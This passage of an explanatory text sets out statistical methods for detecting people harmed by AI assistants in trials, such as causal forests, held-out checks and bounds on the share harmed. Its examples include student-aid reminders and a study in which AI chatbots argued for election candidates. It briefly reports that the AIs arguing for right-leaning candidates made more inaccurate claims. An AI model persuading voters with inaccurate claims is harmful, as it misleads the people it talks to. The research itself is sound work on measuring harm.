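$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)^2}$$

$Y_i$ is the person's score, and $\hat m(X_i)$ is her expected score, which a separate forest predicts without using her own result. $T_i$ is 1 if she had the assistant and 0 if she didn't, and $\hat e(X_i)$ is her chance of getting it. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the treatment residual is +0.5 for everyone who has it and −0.5 for everyone else. The formula then gives −5 for the four people in the table.

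Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, note that researchers can enter the true assignment probabilities if they know them. Otherwise, the grf package estimates them from the data without alerting the user, so researchers running a trial should enter the true probabilities.

Outside a trial, the residuals also help to correct for differences between people who chose the assistant and people who didn't. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager ran simulations in which effects varied and the same traits influenced both treatment and outcome, and using residuals cut the squared error by more than half. But the correction may be incomplete. *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) reports simulations in which the way grf makes the predictions left some bias. The bias went away when the researchers divided the data into several parts and predicted each part from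 the others.

### Confidence intervals and their conditions

grf grows its trees in small batches to estimate how uncertain a result is. All the trees in a batch draw on the same random half of the participants, and each batch uses a different half. Maria's estimate depends heavily on who happened to take part if it varies much more between batches than the differences among trees within a batch would explain. In that case, her confidence interval should be wide.

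The mathematical guarantee behind these intervals has several conditions:

- the trees are honest, and each uses only a small part of the data;
- every split leaves at least a set share of people on each side;
- every characteristic has some chance of selection at each split;
- outcomes change gradually with people's characteristics, without sudden jumps;
- every kind of person has a reasonable chance of being in either condition;
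- participants are independent of one another.

A randomized trial satisfies the fifth condition. The fourth may fail if, for example, an assistant's advice becomes harmful as soon as someone's debts exceed their savings. The sixth fails if researchers recruit through a few debt charities, because clients of the same charity may have things in common that affect how they respond. Athey and Wager faced this problem with data on students from 76 schools, so they drew whole schools at random for each tree instead of individual students.

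The guarantee also holds only as a trial grows without limit, and real trials can be far from that. Wager and Athey simulated trials of 10,000 people in which the effect rose to a sharp peak for people who scored high on two characteristics. When the forest used only those two characteristics, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. With six irrelevant characteristics added, the figure fell to 73%. The forest had averaged people at the peak with others who benefited less, so its intervals were centred on the wrong value.

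Each interval also applies to one kind of person at a time. Suppose a researcher calculates 95% intervals for 1,000 participants and looks for any that lie entirely below zero. Even if the assistant affects nobody, about 25 will do so on average, so an interval below zero doesn't by itself show that the participant was harmed.

### What goes in and what must stay out

For a trial of an assistant, useful inputs include:

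- lasting traits, such as age, education and trait reactance;
- earlier use of AI, and trust in it before the chat;
- the severity of the problem the person wants help with;
- circumstances such as debt, bereavement or living alone;
- the person's starting score on the outcome.

Researchers must record all of these before anyone uses the assistant. They should leave out the length and tone of the conversation, whether the person followed the advice, and any annoyance, satisfaction or trust reported afterwards.

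Measurements taken after the chat are especially dangerous in a forest because the algorithm searches for the splits that separate effects most. In the earlier example of trust reported at the end of a trial, the false gap of 20 points between the two halves would score $0.25 \times 20^2 = 100$, far more than any real difference in this section, so the algorithm would probably split on trust first. Honesty doesn't prevent this error, because the false difference comes from when the question was asked rather than from chance, and would appear again in the other half of the data and in a second trial.

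### Turning estimates into a group

A causal forest estimates an effect for each combination of characteristics, so it takes another step to identify groups that a company could act on. One way is to rank participants by estimated effect and compare the characteristics of the lowest fifth with everyone else's. Another is to grow a single small tree, which is less accurate but produces groups that are easy to describe, such as "over 60 and never used AI".

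Researchers often also count how many times the trees split on each characteristic. This count can understate the importance of yes-or-no variables, because a tree can split on one only once along any branch but can split on age repeatedly. Athey, Keleher and Spiess therefore checked the yes-or-no variables separately in their financial-aid trial. They found that whether a student was still enrolled predicted the effect of the reminders about as well as the forest's estimates did. Being behind on a loan is also a yes-or-no variable, so researchers could easily overlook it too.

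### Harm that a forest can miss

Causal forests are poor at finding very small groups. If an assistant harms 20 people in a trial of 1,000, a subsample of half the participants will contain about 10 of them. With honest splitting, about 5 of them help choose the splits and the other 5 help estimate the effect. Only two or three of the 5 used for the estimate will have been given the assistant.

The splitting score also favours larger groups. If 2% of people lose 6 points while everyone else gains 4, separating them scores $0.0196 \times 10^2 = 1.96$. A split into two equal halves that gain 5.5 and 2.5 points scores $0.25 \times 3^2 = 2.25$. The algorithm would make the equal split first, although nobody in either half appears to be harmed.

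Letting trees make very small leaves creates a different problem. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) proves that the usual splitting rules often separate a handful of people at the end of a scale, such as the very oldest participants, even when the treatment has the same effect on everyone. An estimate from so few people can be badly wrong, and honesty doesn't prevent this. The tree can still be accurate on average, because the errors affect only a few people. But they could mislead an evaluator looking for the most harmed group, since the most extreme estimates are likely to come from these tiny leaves.

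Forests avoid some of this if the software forbids lopsided splits, which the theory behind their confidence intervals assumes it does. But forbidding them also makes it harder to isolate a small group that really is harmed.

Irrelevant characteristics make every group harder to find. If only one of 100 characteristics matters and the algorithm considers 10 at random at each split, the one that matters will be available a tenth of the time. To reduce this problem, Athey and Wager first grew a pilot forest on all the characteristics and then a second forest on those that the pilot had split on reasonably often. It also helps to leave out characteristics that nobody has reason to think influence the effect.

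Even when the forest finds the right characteristic, it tends to pull estimates towards the average. Suppose people like Maria lose 6 points, but only 40% of the weight in her estimate comes from them and the other 60% from people who gain 4. Her estimated effect will be $0.4 \times (-6) + 0.6 \times 4 = 0$, which hides the harm, though her estimate might still be among the lowest.

Noise can also make effects look more varied than they are. Athey, Keleher and Spiess warn about both problems. Although one year of their experiment included 25,167 students, they did not rely on the forest's theoretical guarantees. They used its estimates to rank students and then measured the effects in the ranked groups separately, an approach the next section discusses.

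Finally, a forest can't find a moderator that nobody measured. If the data included only age and sex, it would miss the deferential people harmed in the earlier example, however large the trial. A uniform result means only that the effect doesn't detectably vary with the characteristics the researchers supplied.

### Alternatives

Meta-learners are recipes for turning ordinary prediction methods into estimates of effects. The simplest, called the T-learner, trains one model on each condition and subtracts their predictions, with the drawback described earlier. The R-learner, from Nie and Wager's *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017), uses the same two residuals as a causal forest. It looks for the function $\tau$ that minimises

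$$\sum_i \Big[\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big) - \tau(X_i)\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)\Big]^2$$

plus a penalty for complexity. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) gives an equivalent version that is easier to picture. Divide each person's outcome residual by her treatment residual, then train a model to predict the result from her characteristics. For the four people in the table above, the results are −8, −4, −6 and −2, which average −5.

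Researchers can use almost any prediction method for that last step. If they expect the effect to change steadily with trait reactance, they can fit a straight line, which needs much less data than a forest. Confidence intervals are harder to get in general because they depend on the method chosen.

A Bayesian causal forest, which Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) introduced in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, models the outcome as

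$$Y = \mu(x) + \tau(x)\,T + \text{error}$$

In this formula, $\mu(x)$ is the score without the assistant and $\tau(x)$ is the assistant's effect. *Stochastic Tree Ensembles for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2022) explains that each part has its own set of trees and its own prior, which is the set of assumptions the model has before it is fitted to the data. The researcher can therefore let scores vary a lot between people while assuming that effects vary only a little.

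The model can also give the probability that the effect on a certain kind of person is below zero, which is a natural measure of the risk of harm. But its standard prior pulls estimates towards the same effect for everyone, so it can hide harm to a small group, as partial pooling can.

Simpler models can also do better than forests. In the financial-aid trial, Athey, Keleher and Spiess found that a basic regression on each student's predicted chance of renewing chose whom to remind substantially better than the causal forest did. In a trial of one or two thousand people, a few planned subgroup tests will probably reveal more than a forest. A forest makes more sense for a company that can randomize a change to its assistant across hundreds of thousands of users, if it asks them the right questions first.

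## Checking whether a discovered group is real

Researchers who search for a harmed group will usually find one that appears harmed, even when the assistant harms nobody. Suppose an assistant raises everyone's outcome by 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers divide the 1,000 people in its trial into ten equal groups by age. Each group has 50 people with the assistant and 50 without, so the standard error of its estimated effect is 0.2 standard deviations, twice the true effect.

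The lowest of ten such estimates falls, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true value. The worst-looking group will therefore show an average effect of about $0.1 - 1.54 \times 0.2 = -0.21$, an apparent loss about twice as large as its members' true gain. At least one group will appear to lose in about 97% of such trials, and the worst group's loss will be statistically significant in about 7%.

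The researchers were right to form these ten groups without using the results. Their mistake would be to pick the group with the worst estimate and then trust that estimate. Honest splitting in a causal forest doesn't prevent this, because researchers can still pick the lowest of many honest estimates and trust it. A forest also gives them far more than ten groups to choose from.

### Testing the group on other people

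The remedy is to find the group using data from some participants and estimate its effect using data from others, called held-out data. If the researchers search among 500 people, the worst-looking of the ten age groups will seem to lose about 0.34 standard deviations. That apparent loss comes from chance variation among the 50 people in the group, so the same age group among the other 500 will show the true gain of 0.1 on average. Holding out data leaves only 50 people for the new estimate, which makes it less precise, with a standard error of 0.28.

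Cross-fitting recovers some of this precision. In the trial of student-aid reminders mentioned earlier, Athey, Keleher and Spiess used a version with ten parts:

1. Randomly divide the participants into ten equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a forest on the other nine.
3. Use that forest to predict effects for the people set aside, and rank them.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once.
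5. Combine people of similar rank from all ten parts, and compare the outcomes of those who got the treatment with those who didn't.

The final estimates include everyone, but no one's own outcome affects which group they are assigned to. One drawback is that this tests ten slightly different forests, while a company would probably use an eleventh, trained on everyone.

A single random split can also mislead. Researchers who try several may unintentionally settle on the one that supports what they expected. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) recommend making many splits and reporting the median estimate. They double the median p-value, so a median of 0.02 becomes 0.04. They also take the medians of the upper and lower ends of the confidence intervals, but combining 95% intervals this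 way guarantees only 90% confidence.

### Four checks on a ranking

Researchers can run four checks on the predictions, each using people whom the algorithm didn't learn from:

| Check | What it takes in, besides predicted effects | What it returns | Can it show a negative effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration regression | Outcomes and who had the assistant | A slope showing how well predicted differences match real ones | Not by itself; the slope shows only that effects vary |
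| Sorted group effects | Outcomes and who had the assistant | An average effect for each group, from lowest predicted effect to highest | Yes |
| Comparison of characteristics | Traits measured before the trial | Average traits of the least and most affected groups | No, it only describes the groups |
| Rank-weighted average treatment effect | Outcomes and who had the assistant | One score for how well the ranking separates large effects from small ones | No, only that effects vary |

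The first three checks come from Chernozhukov and colleagues, who treat the algorithm's predictions as a rough guide that may be badly wrong. The checks work with any algorithm because they aren't meant to produce a trustworthy estimate for every kind of person, which would require strong assumptions about the algorithm.

**Calibration regression.** In its simplest form, the regression is

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 (T - p) + \beta_2 (T - p)(\hat\tau - \bar\tau) + \text{error}$$

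Here $T$ is 1 for people given the assistant and 0 for everyone else, $p$ is the probability of being given the assistant, $\hat\tau$ is a person's predicted effect and $\bar\tau$ is the average prediction. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the average effect. The slope $\beta_2$ is 1 if the predicted differences are the right size on average, and 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the real effects.

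Suppose the average effect is +2 points, the average prediction is also +2, and the forest predicts a loss of 6 points for people like Maria. If the slope is 0.5, real differences are half as large as predicted, and the corrected estimate for her is $2 + 0.5 \times (-6 - 2) = -2$. If the slope is 0.25, the corrected estimate is zero.

A slope clearly above zero is evidence that effects vary, but they might vary only between a small benefit and a large one. A slope near zero is poor evidence that nobody was harmed, because it could mean either that effects don't vary or that the algorithm failed to detect the variation. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that algorithms may fail in this way when a trial measures many characteristics of few people.

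**Sorted group effects** are the most direct check for harm. Researchers sort the held-out people by predicted effect, divide them into groups (five equal ones, for example), and estimate the assistant's effect in each from actual outcomes. A confidence interval entirely below zero for the lowest fifth is good evidence that the assistant harmed that group on average. The loss among the Kenyan business owners who seemed likely to benefit less is an estimate for a group of this kind.

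Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment that affected nobody to show why the actual outcomes matter. They trained a random forest on 500 people, and its predictions made the groups look very different. Estimates from the outcomes of 500 other people were closer to the true effect of zero in every group.

A small harmed group can still disappear into the lowest fifth. Suppose 5% of people lose 0.4 standard deviations and everyone else gains 0.1. Even if the forest ranks all the harmed people lowest, they make up only a quarter of the lowest fifth, whose average effect is

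$$0.25 \times (-0.4) + 0.75 \times 0.1 = -0.025$$

Looking at the lowest twentieth would isolate them. But in a trial of 1,000 people that group is only 50 people, and a test would miss a loss of 0.4 about 70% of the time. Researchers should choose the group size before they see the results, because trying several sizes and reporting the worst would bring back the original problem.

**Comparison of characteristics.** This check compares the people in the lowest and highest groups. For example, the average age might be 61 in one and 38 in the other. The check is worth doing only after others have shown that effects vary, because the algorithm ranks people using these same characteristics. If it split on age by chance, the two groups will differ in age among held-out people too, even if the assistant affects everyone equally.

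**Rank-weighted average treatment effect.** Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start with a curve. For the share $u$ of people who come first in a ranking, its height is

$$\text{TOC}(u) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{first } u \text{ of the ranking}] - \text{ATE}$$

The curve reaches zero when $u$ is 1, because everyone is then included. The rank-weighted average treatment effect is a weighted average of the curve's height. The check uses only the order of the ranking, so it works even if the predicted effects are the wrong size, and researchers can also apply it to a simple rule such as "oldest first".

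In the earlier money example, 800 people gain 4 points and 200 lose 6, for an average of +2. If a ranking puts the 200 first, the curve's height at $u = 0.2$ is $-6 - 2 = -8$. Suppose the developer improves the assistant so that everyone's result rises by 10 points. Nobody is now harmed, but the height is still $4 - 12 = -8$. To see harm, researchers have to add the overall average back, which gives the actual effect on the first fifth.

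### Reminders to renew student aid

The student-aid trial had enough people for these checks to be informative. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, tested reminders to renew financial aid on more than 53,000 community-college students. Some got only the college's usual emails, while others also got a series of texts and emails. The extra reminders raised the share who met the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018.

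Athey, Keleher and Spiess found calibration slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, all significantly above zero. Effects therefore varied between students, but by less than the forests predicted. Students with above-median predicted effects gained about three to five percentage points more than those below the median. The finer ranking was rough, and in one analysis students in the third quarter of predicted effects gained slightly more than those in the top quarter.

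No group appeared to be harmed. The published figures imply that the lowest quarter of students still gained about three or four points in 2017 and eight or nine in 2018. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Athey and colleagues' conclusion that the reminders were unlikely to have put any students off applying. With over 6,000 students in each quarter in 2017, they would probably have noticed if a whole quarter had done several points worse, but they could easily have missed a smaller group. If 2% of all students became 20 points less likely to apply, and the forest ranked all of them lowest, they would make up 8% of the lowest quarter. If the rest of that quarter gained 5 points, its average effect would still be +3 points.

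The researchers also used the 2017 data to estimate, without a new trial, what would happen if the university could send reminders to only half of the students. To evaluate a rule for choosing that half, they used the outcomes of students the rule would select who had happened to get reminders, and of students it wouldn't select who hadn't got them.

| Who gets reminders | Share applying by the deadline |
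|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to apply without one | About 38.5% |
| A random half | About 40% |
| The half with the largest effects predicted by the forest | 41.2% |
| Everyone | About 43% |

Sending reminders to the students at greatest risk of missing the deadline worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random, probably because the reminders worked better on students who were already fairly close to applying.

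### Voters who talked to an AI

Studies of AI persuasion have used causal forests on much smaller samples. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people chat with an AI that argued for one of two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In Canada, the AI ran on versions of GPT, DeepSeek or Llama. In both countries, participants who talked to opposing AIs ended up about 10 points apart on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference.

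Lin and colleagues ran the forests as an exploratory analysis after seeing the main results. According to the journal's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they added the analysis after a referee asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others. The referee later objected that the paper discussed the forest results as if they confirmed a prediction, and the researchers relabelled them "post hoc".

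For Canada, the researchers trained a forest on some participants, using 19 characteristics, and estimated effects for others. Trust in AI mattered most, and people who trusted it more moved further towards the AI's candidate. In Poland, age mattered most, and older people moved less. People more involved in politics also tended to move less. The researchers told the referee that the AI still had a significant effect on people with little trust in AI, so distrust seems to have weakened persuasion without reversing it on average.

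A small group that moved the wrong way could still have gone unnoticed. The published curves vary one characteristic at a time and hold the others at their medians, so they can't reveal a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as politically active older people who distrust AI. The median voter is also an odd reference point when many people are near either end of the scale.

The Canadian forest also used only the roughly 770 people who had talked to the standard version of the AI. Judging by the published standard errors, even a planned test on a tenth of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reversal only if the effect in that group was about −11 points. That is slightly larger than the average effect and in the opposite direction.

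Finding such a group wouldn't have shown harm, because preferring a different candidate doesn't make a voter worse off. False beliefs would be a better measure of harm. The AIs that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, and voters who trusted AI may have been more likely to believe them.

### Messages about saving electricity

A trial in Beijing had far fewer participants but measured what people did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, studied 233 university students from November 2024 to January 2025. All of them got weekly reports on their electricity and hot-water use, as either text or an image. A third also got personalized suggestions written by models from OpenAI's o1 family. The reports with suggestions cut electricity use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day compared with the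 text reports. The fall in hot-water use was smaller and not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues then averaged four meta-learners to predict the effect on each student. They predicted savings for 76.7% of the students who got suggestions. Random error alone could explain the predicted increases for the other 23.3%. If the suggestions saved every student the average prediction of 0.22 standard deviations, and the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, about 23% of students would still have a predicted increase. A sorted-group check would show whether the increases were real by comparing the actual consumption of students with predicted increases, with and without the suggestions.

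The researchers also described the quarter of students with the largest predicted electricity savings, who had stronger environmental attitudes and more money to live on. To look for harm, they would need to examine the quarter with the smallest predicted savings. The electricity analysis included 169 students, so each of these quarters would contain only about 14 who got suggestions.

Li and colleagues also grouped students by how their consumption changed over the five weeks. They called one group "adverse responders" because its members kept using more than they had at the start. A student might use more electricity in January because of the cold or an approaching exam, so the increase alone doesn't show that the messages backfired. For electricity, the pattern was less common among students who received the suggestions (6.5%) than among those who received only the text report (16.3%),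 so the suggestions may have prevented some increases.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way in the voter study. People at the top of a scale can only stay there or go down, and Canadians who were already 100% certain to vote became slightly less certain after talking to an AI that supported their candidate, Mark Carney. Neither pattern is evidence of harm without a randomized comparison among people who started in the same position.

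The Beijing trial was too small to find a harmed minority unless the effect was very large. Its published results imply that a planned test on a fifth of the students would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in electricity use only if the increase was at least about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per day, more than half of what a typical room in the text group used. Every student also got a report comparing them with their peers, the kind of feedback that led low users in San Marcos to use more electricity. The trial couldn't show whether this happened in Beijing because it had no group without a report. Measuring electricity use could also miss harm, since a student who made herself miserable by taking cold showers would count as a success.

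### Repeating the trial with new people

Held-out data protect against groups that turn up in the search by chance, but not against problems that affect the whole trial. The people used to find a group and the people used to test it were recruited the same way, talked to the same version of the assistant and answered the same questions. The strongest check is therefore a second trial with new participants.

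Before the new study starts, the researchers should write the group down as a rule anyone could apply, such as "over 60 and never used AI". If they can't put the group into words, they can keep the original forest unchanged and use it to classify the new participants. They then have one group to test and one predicted direction, so they no longer have to correct for the search that found the group.

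Researchers should plan the new trial around a smaller loss than the first trial suggested. If the estimated loss was 0.4 standard deviations, a trial with 196 people from the group would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that large. If the true loss is 0.2, that trial will miss it about 70% of the time, and the researchers would need 784 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The student-aid and voter studies offer partial replications. Athey, Keleher and Spiess found that effects varied in both years, but they trained a separate forest on each year's data. Ranking the 2018 students with the 2017 forest would have been a stricter test. Lin and colleagues report that trust in AI and political involvement were related to persuasion across their experiments, which is encouraging because the voters and candidates were different. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them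 (Nature Asia, 2025), and they might respond differently to an AI that hid its purpose.

An AI assistant may also have changed by the time of the second trial. If the second trial finds no harm, the first finding may have been due to chance, or the new version may be less harmful to the group. Randomly assigning people to the old version, the new version, or a comparison condition would help distinguish these explanations, provided the old version is still available and the possible harm is mild enough to justify testing that version again.

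## How many people could be harmed

Even if a second trial confirms that people behind on a loan do worse with an assistant on average, researchers won't know how many people it harmed. Whether a group gains or loses on average, it can include both people the assistant helped and people it hurt. Statisticians call the share of people whose own outcome is worse with a treatment than without it the fraction negatively affected. Even a perfect trial usually can't measure this share, but *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how to calculate the smallest and largest values that fit the data.

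### Why a perfect trial is not enough

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die in both the drug group and the placebo group. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10% who would otherwise have lived. Each patient gets only the drug or the placebo, so both possibilities produce the same death rates, however many patients take part.

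The difference would matter a great deal to a patient. If the drug also relieved pain, everybody would want it in the first case, but perhaps only people in severe pain would think it worth the risk in the second.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose a trial of a money assistant records whether people pay all their bills on time. A share $p_0$ of people would do so without the assistant, and a share $p_1$ would do so with it. If $h$ is the fraction negatively affected, people fall into four types:

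| Pays on time without the assistant | Pays on time with it | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $p_0 - h$ |
| Yes | No (harmed) | $h$ |
| No | Yes (helped) | $p_1 - p_0 + h$ |
| No | No | $1 - p_1 - h$ |

The first two shares add up to $p_0$, and the first and third add up to $p_1$. The trial reveals both totals but not $h$. Since none of the four shares can be negative,

$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_1) \ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)$$

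Anyone the assistant harms would have paid on time without it but fails to pay on time with it. The upper bound on the share of people harmed is therefore the share who would pay on time without the assistant or the share who fail to pay on time with it, whichever is smaller. The lower bound is above zero only if the assistant reduces the overall share who pay on time.

If that share rises from 60% to 65%, the fraction negatively affected could be anywhere from 0 to 35%. Here are three of the patterns that fit:

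| Pay on time either way | Harmed | Helped | Miss a bill either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| 39% | 21% | 26% | 14% |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 0% |

In every row, the share of people the assistant helps is 5 percentage points larger than the share it harms, which is the average effect. A trial with a million participants would give the same range of 0 to 35% for the share harmed, because the range doesn't come from sampling error. In a smaller trial, sampling error adds uncertainty at both ends.

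### How dividing people into groups helps

Covariates, which are characteristics measured before treatment, can narrow the range. Suppose the trial consists of two equal groups, people with savings and people without:

| Group | On time without the assistant | On time with it | Bounds on the harmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 80% | 95% | 0 to 5% |
| Without savings | 40% | 35% | 5% to 40% |
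| Everyone | 60% | 65% | 2.5% to 22.5% |

Each bound in the bottom row is the average of the two groups' bounds. The assistant can have harmed at most 5% of people with savings, because only 5% of them miss a bill with the assistant. Among people without savings, the share who pay on time falls by 5 percentage points, so the assistant must have harmed at least 5% of them.

Kallus proves that the narrowest possible bounds on the share of people harmed come from calculating bounds for each group of people with the same covariates, then averaging them. In one simulation, the bounds shrank from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the covariates became better at predicting outcomes.

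Dividing people into groups doesn't always narrow the bounds. If the share paying on time had risen from 70% to 75% in one group and from 50% to 55% in the other, the upper bounds would be 25% and 45%, which average to 35%, the same as before. The lower bound rises only if the assistant helps on average in some groups and harms on average in others.

Kallus also used covariates to reanalyse an experiment in France in which unemployed people received standard benefits or counselling from a public or private provider. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling would have slightly raised employment on average, and without covariates the data were consistent with nobody being harmed. With covariates, the whole confidence interval for the lower bound on the share of people harmed was above zero, so the change would have harmed somebody.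 The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Researchers can't identify the individuals from this analysis, but they could start by looking at the kinds of people who did worse on average.

The lower bound can also be positive when the assistant harms nobody, because some groups appear to lose by chance and their losses add up to a positive total. Kallus reduces this problem with cross-fitting, as in the student-aid trial. In a large randomized trial, poor predictions should then make the bounds too wide rather than too narrow.

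### Assumptions that narrow the range further

People who would pay their bills on time without the assistant are probably also more likely than others in their group to do so with it. If so, the share of each group that is harmed is at most $p_0(1 - p_1)$, which is what it would be if the two outcomes were independent. This limit is 4% for people with savings and 26% for people without, so the overall upper bound falls from 22.5% to 15%.

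Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm* that nobody can test assumptions like this one, because they concern two outcomes that never occur together. The assumption could easily be wrong for an assistant that gives bad advice. In the index fund experiment, the larger investors were the most likely to choose well on their own and had the most to lose from a misleading chatbot.

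A stronger assumption, called monotonicity, is that the treatment harms nobody. This reduces the range to a single value, zero, but only by assuming the answer. Data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, as the fall among people without savings does here.

Data on what people choose for themselves can also help. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, use an invented trial in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, so the harmed share is between 0 and 21%. They add a survey of the same population, in which 70% of patients choose the treatment and 30% decline it. Combining the two sources shows how each kind of patient would do under either option:

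| Patients | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment | Most that treatment could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment (70%) | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Would decline it (30%) | 47% | 70% | 30% |

The upper bound falls from 21% to 16%, the weighted average of the last column. A patient's own choice works like any other covariate, because it reflects things about the patient that the trial didn't measure.

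If the treatment also never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, the upper bound falls to 11.5%. It stays above zero because Watson and Beckers treat recovery as partly a matter of chance. Someone with a 50% chance of recovery either way could have recovered without the treatment but not with it.

This method requires the trial and the survey to cover the same sort of people. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) consider this highly implausible in practice. People who seek out a money assistant may well be in more financial trouble than people who join a paid study.

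### Counting people who got worse

Some trials report how many participants got worse, but this number can differ from the number harmed. People can get worse for reasons unrelated to the assistant, like the Beijing students whose electricity use may have risen because of the cold. People can also be harmed without getting worse. For example, an assistant harms a woman if her score rises from 50 to 55 when it would have risen to 60 without the assistant.

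Suppose 10% of people with the assistant get worse, compared with 7% in the comparison condition. If "did not get worse" is the good outcome, then $p_0$ is 93% and $p_1$ is 90%. The assistant therefore caused between 3% and 10% of people to get worse. The lower bound is the difference between the two rates, and the 10% who got worse with the assistant is only the upper bound.

When the two rates are equal, the lower bound is zero, but the upper bound is still everyone who got worse. Deterioration rates in the UK trial were similar across conditions, at 6% to 8%, but discussing a problem could still have made some people worse than a hobby chat would have, while preventing a similar number from getting worse.

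### Whether individual harm should guide decisions

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the fraction negatively affected in decisions. Some would give extra weight to the people a treatment harms. Others would consider only average outcomes within identifiable groups, such as people with and without savings.

For an outcome that is either good or bad, the two approaches lead to the same recommendation if helping one person counts as much as harming another, because the average effect is the share of people helped minus the share harmed. Their recommendations differ when harm counts for more. Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the approaches also agree about when the data reveal harm.

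The best argument for using averages is that any other rule produces worse results overall. Dawid and Senn discuss an example from Mueller and Pearl in which a drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it. If each death the drug causes counts as much as three deaths it prevents, the harm outweighs the benefit ($3 \times 21 = 63$, against 49), so doctors would withhold the drug and 28 more of every 100 men would die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that nobody could check such a policy against direct observations, because no one can see which men it spared.

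The best argument on the other side is that causing an injury seems worse than failing to prevent one. The two treatments described earlier each leave 20% of patients dead, but according to Beckers and colleagues, doctors consistently prefer the one that fails to cure some patients to the one that kills some. If only survival rates mattered, doctors should be indifferent.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses a case by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of killing them and one with a 1 in 7 chance. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching to the safer gun prevents death in 14% of cases and causes it in 12%. A rule that counts each death caused twice as heavily as each death prevented would absurdly recommend the more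 dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of these people and cause the rearrest of another 12%. It seems reasonable for the judge to worry more about the second group. But part of the case against bail is that it can put people in jail, and a rule based on averages can count that as a harm.

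Sawant and Stensrud raise two further problems. The first is that the fraction negatively affected treats small and large losses alike, so an assistant that costs someone £5 counts the same as one that costs her her home. The second is that minimising the number of people harmed can rank three options in a circle. They show this with invented results for tuberculosis treatments, whose outcomes they rank from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

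| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so choosing between treatments two at a time can lead in a circle. A company could make the same mistake by comparing each version of an assistant only with the one before. Every update might help at least as many people as it harmed, but most users could still end up worse off than with the first version. Koch and colleagues reply that the circle disappears if the decision-maker evaluates every option against the same full set of alternatives.

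Mueller and Pearl also argue, more practically, that knowing the drug killed 21% of men would give researchers a strong reason to look for a marker that identified those men. Withholding the drug from them alone would raise survival among men from 49% to 70%. Both sides could welcome such a marker, since it would make these men a group with its own average effect. A high upper bound on the share harmed is a weaker reason to search, because the true share could still be zero.

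The two sides would also agree about the money assistant once they knew who had savings. Among people with savings, the share it helps is 15 percentage points larger than the share it harms, which is at most 5%. It therefore helps at least four times as many of them as it harms, which justifies offering it to them even if each harm counts three times as much as each benefit. Both sides would advise against offering it to people without savings, because it harms more of them than it helps. If only people with savings had it, 67.5% of people overall would pay on time, compared with 65% if everyone had it.

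## Evidence on people who cannot ethically be put in a trial

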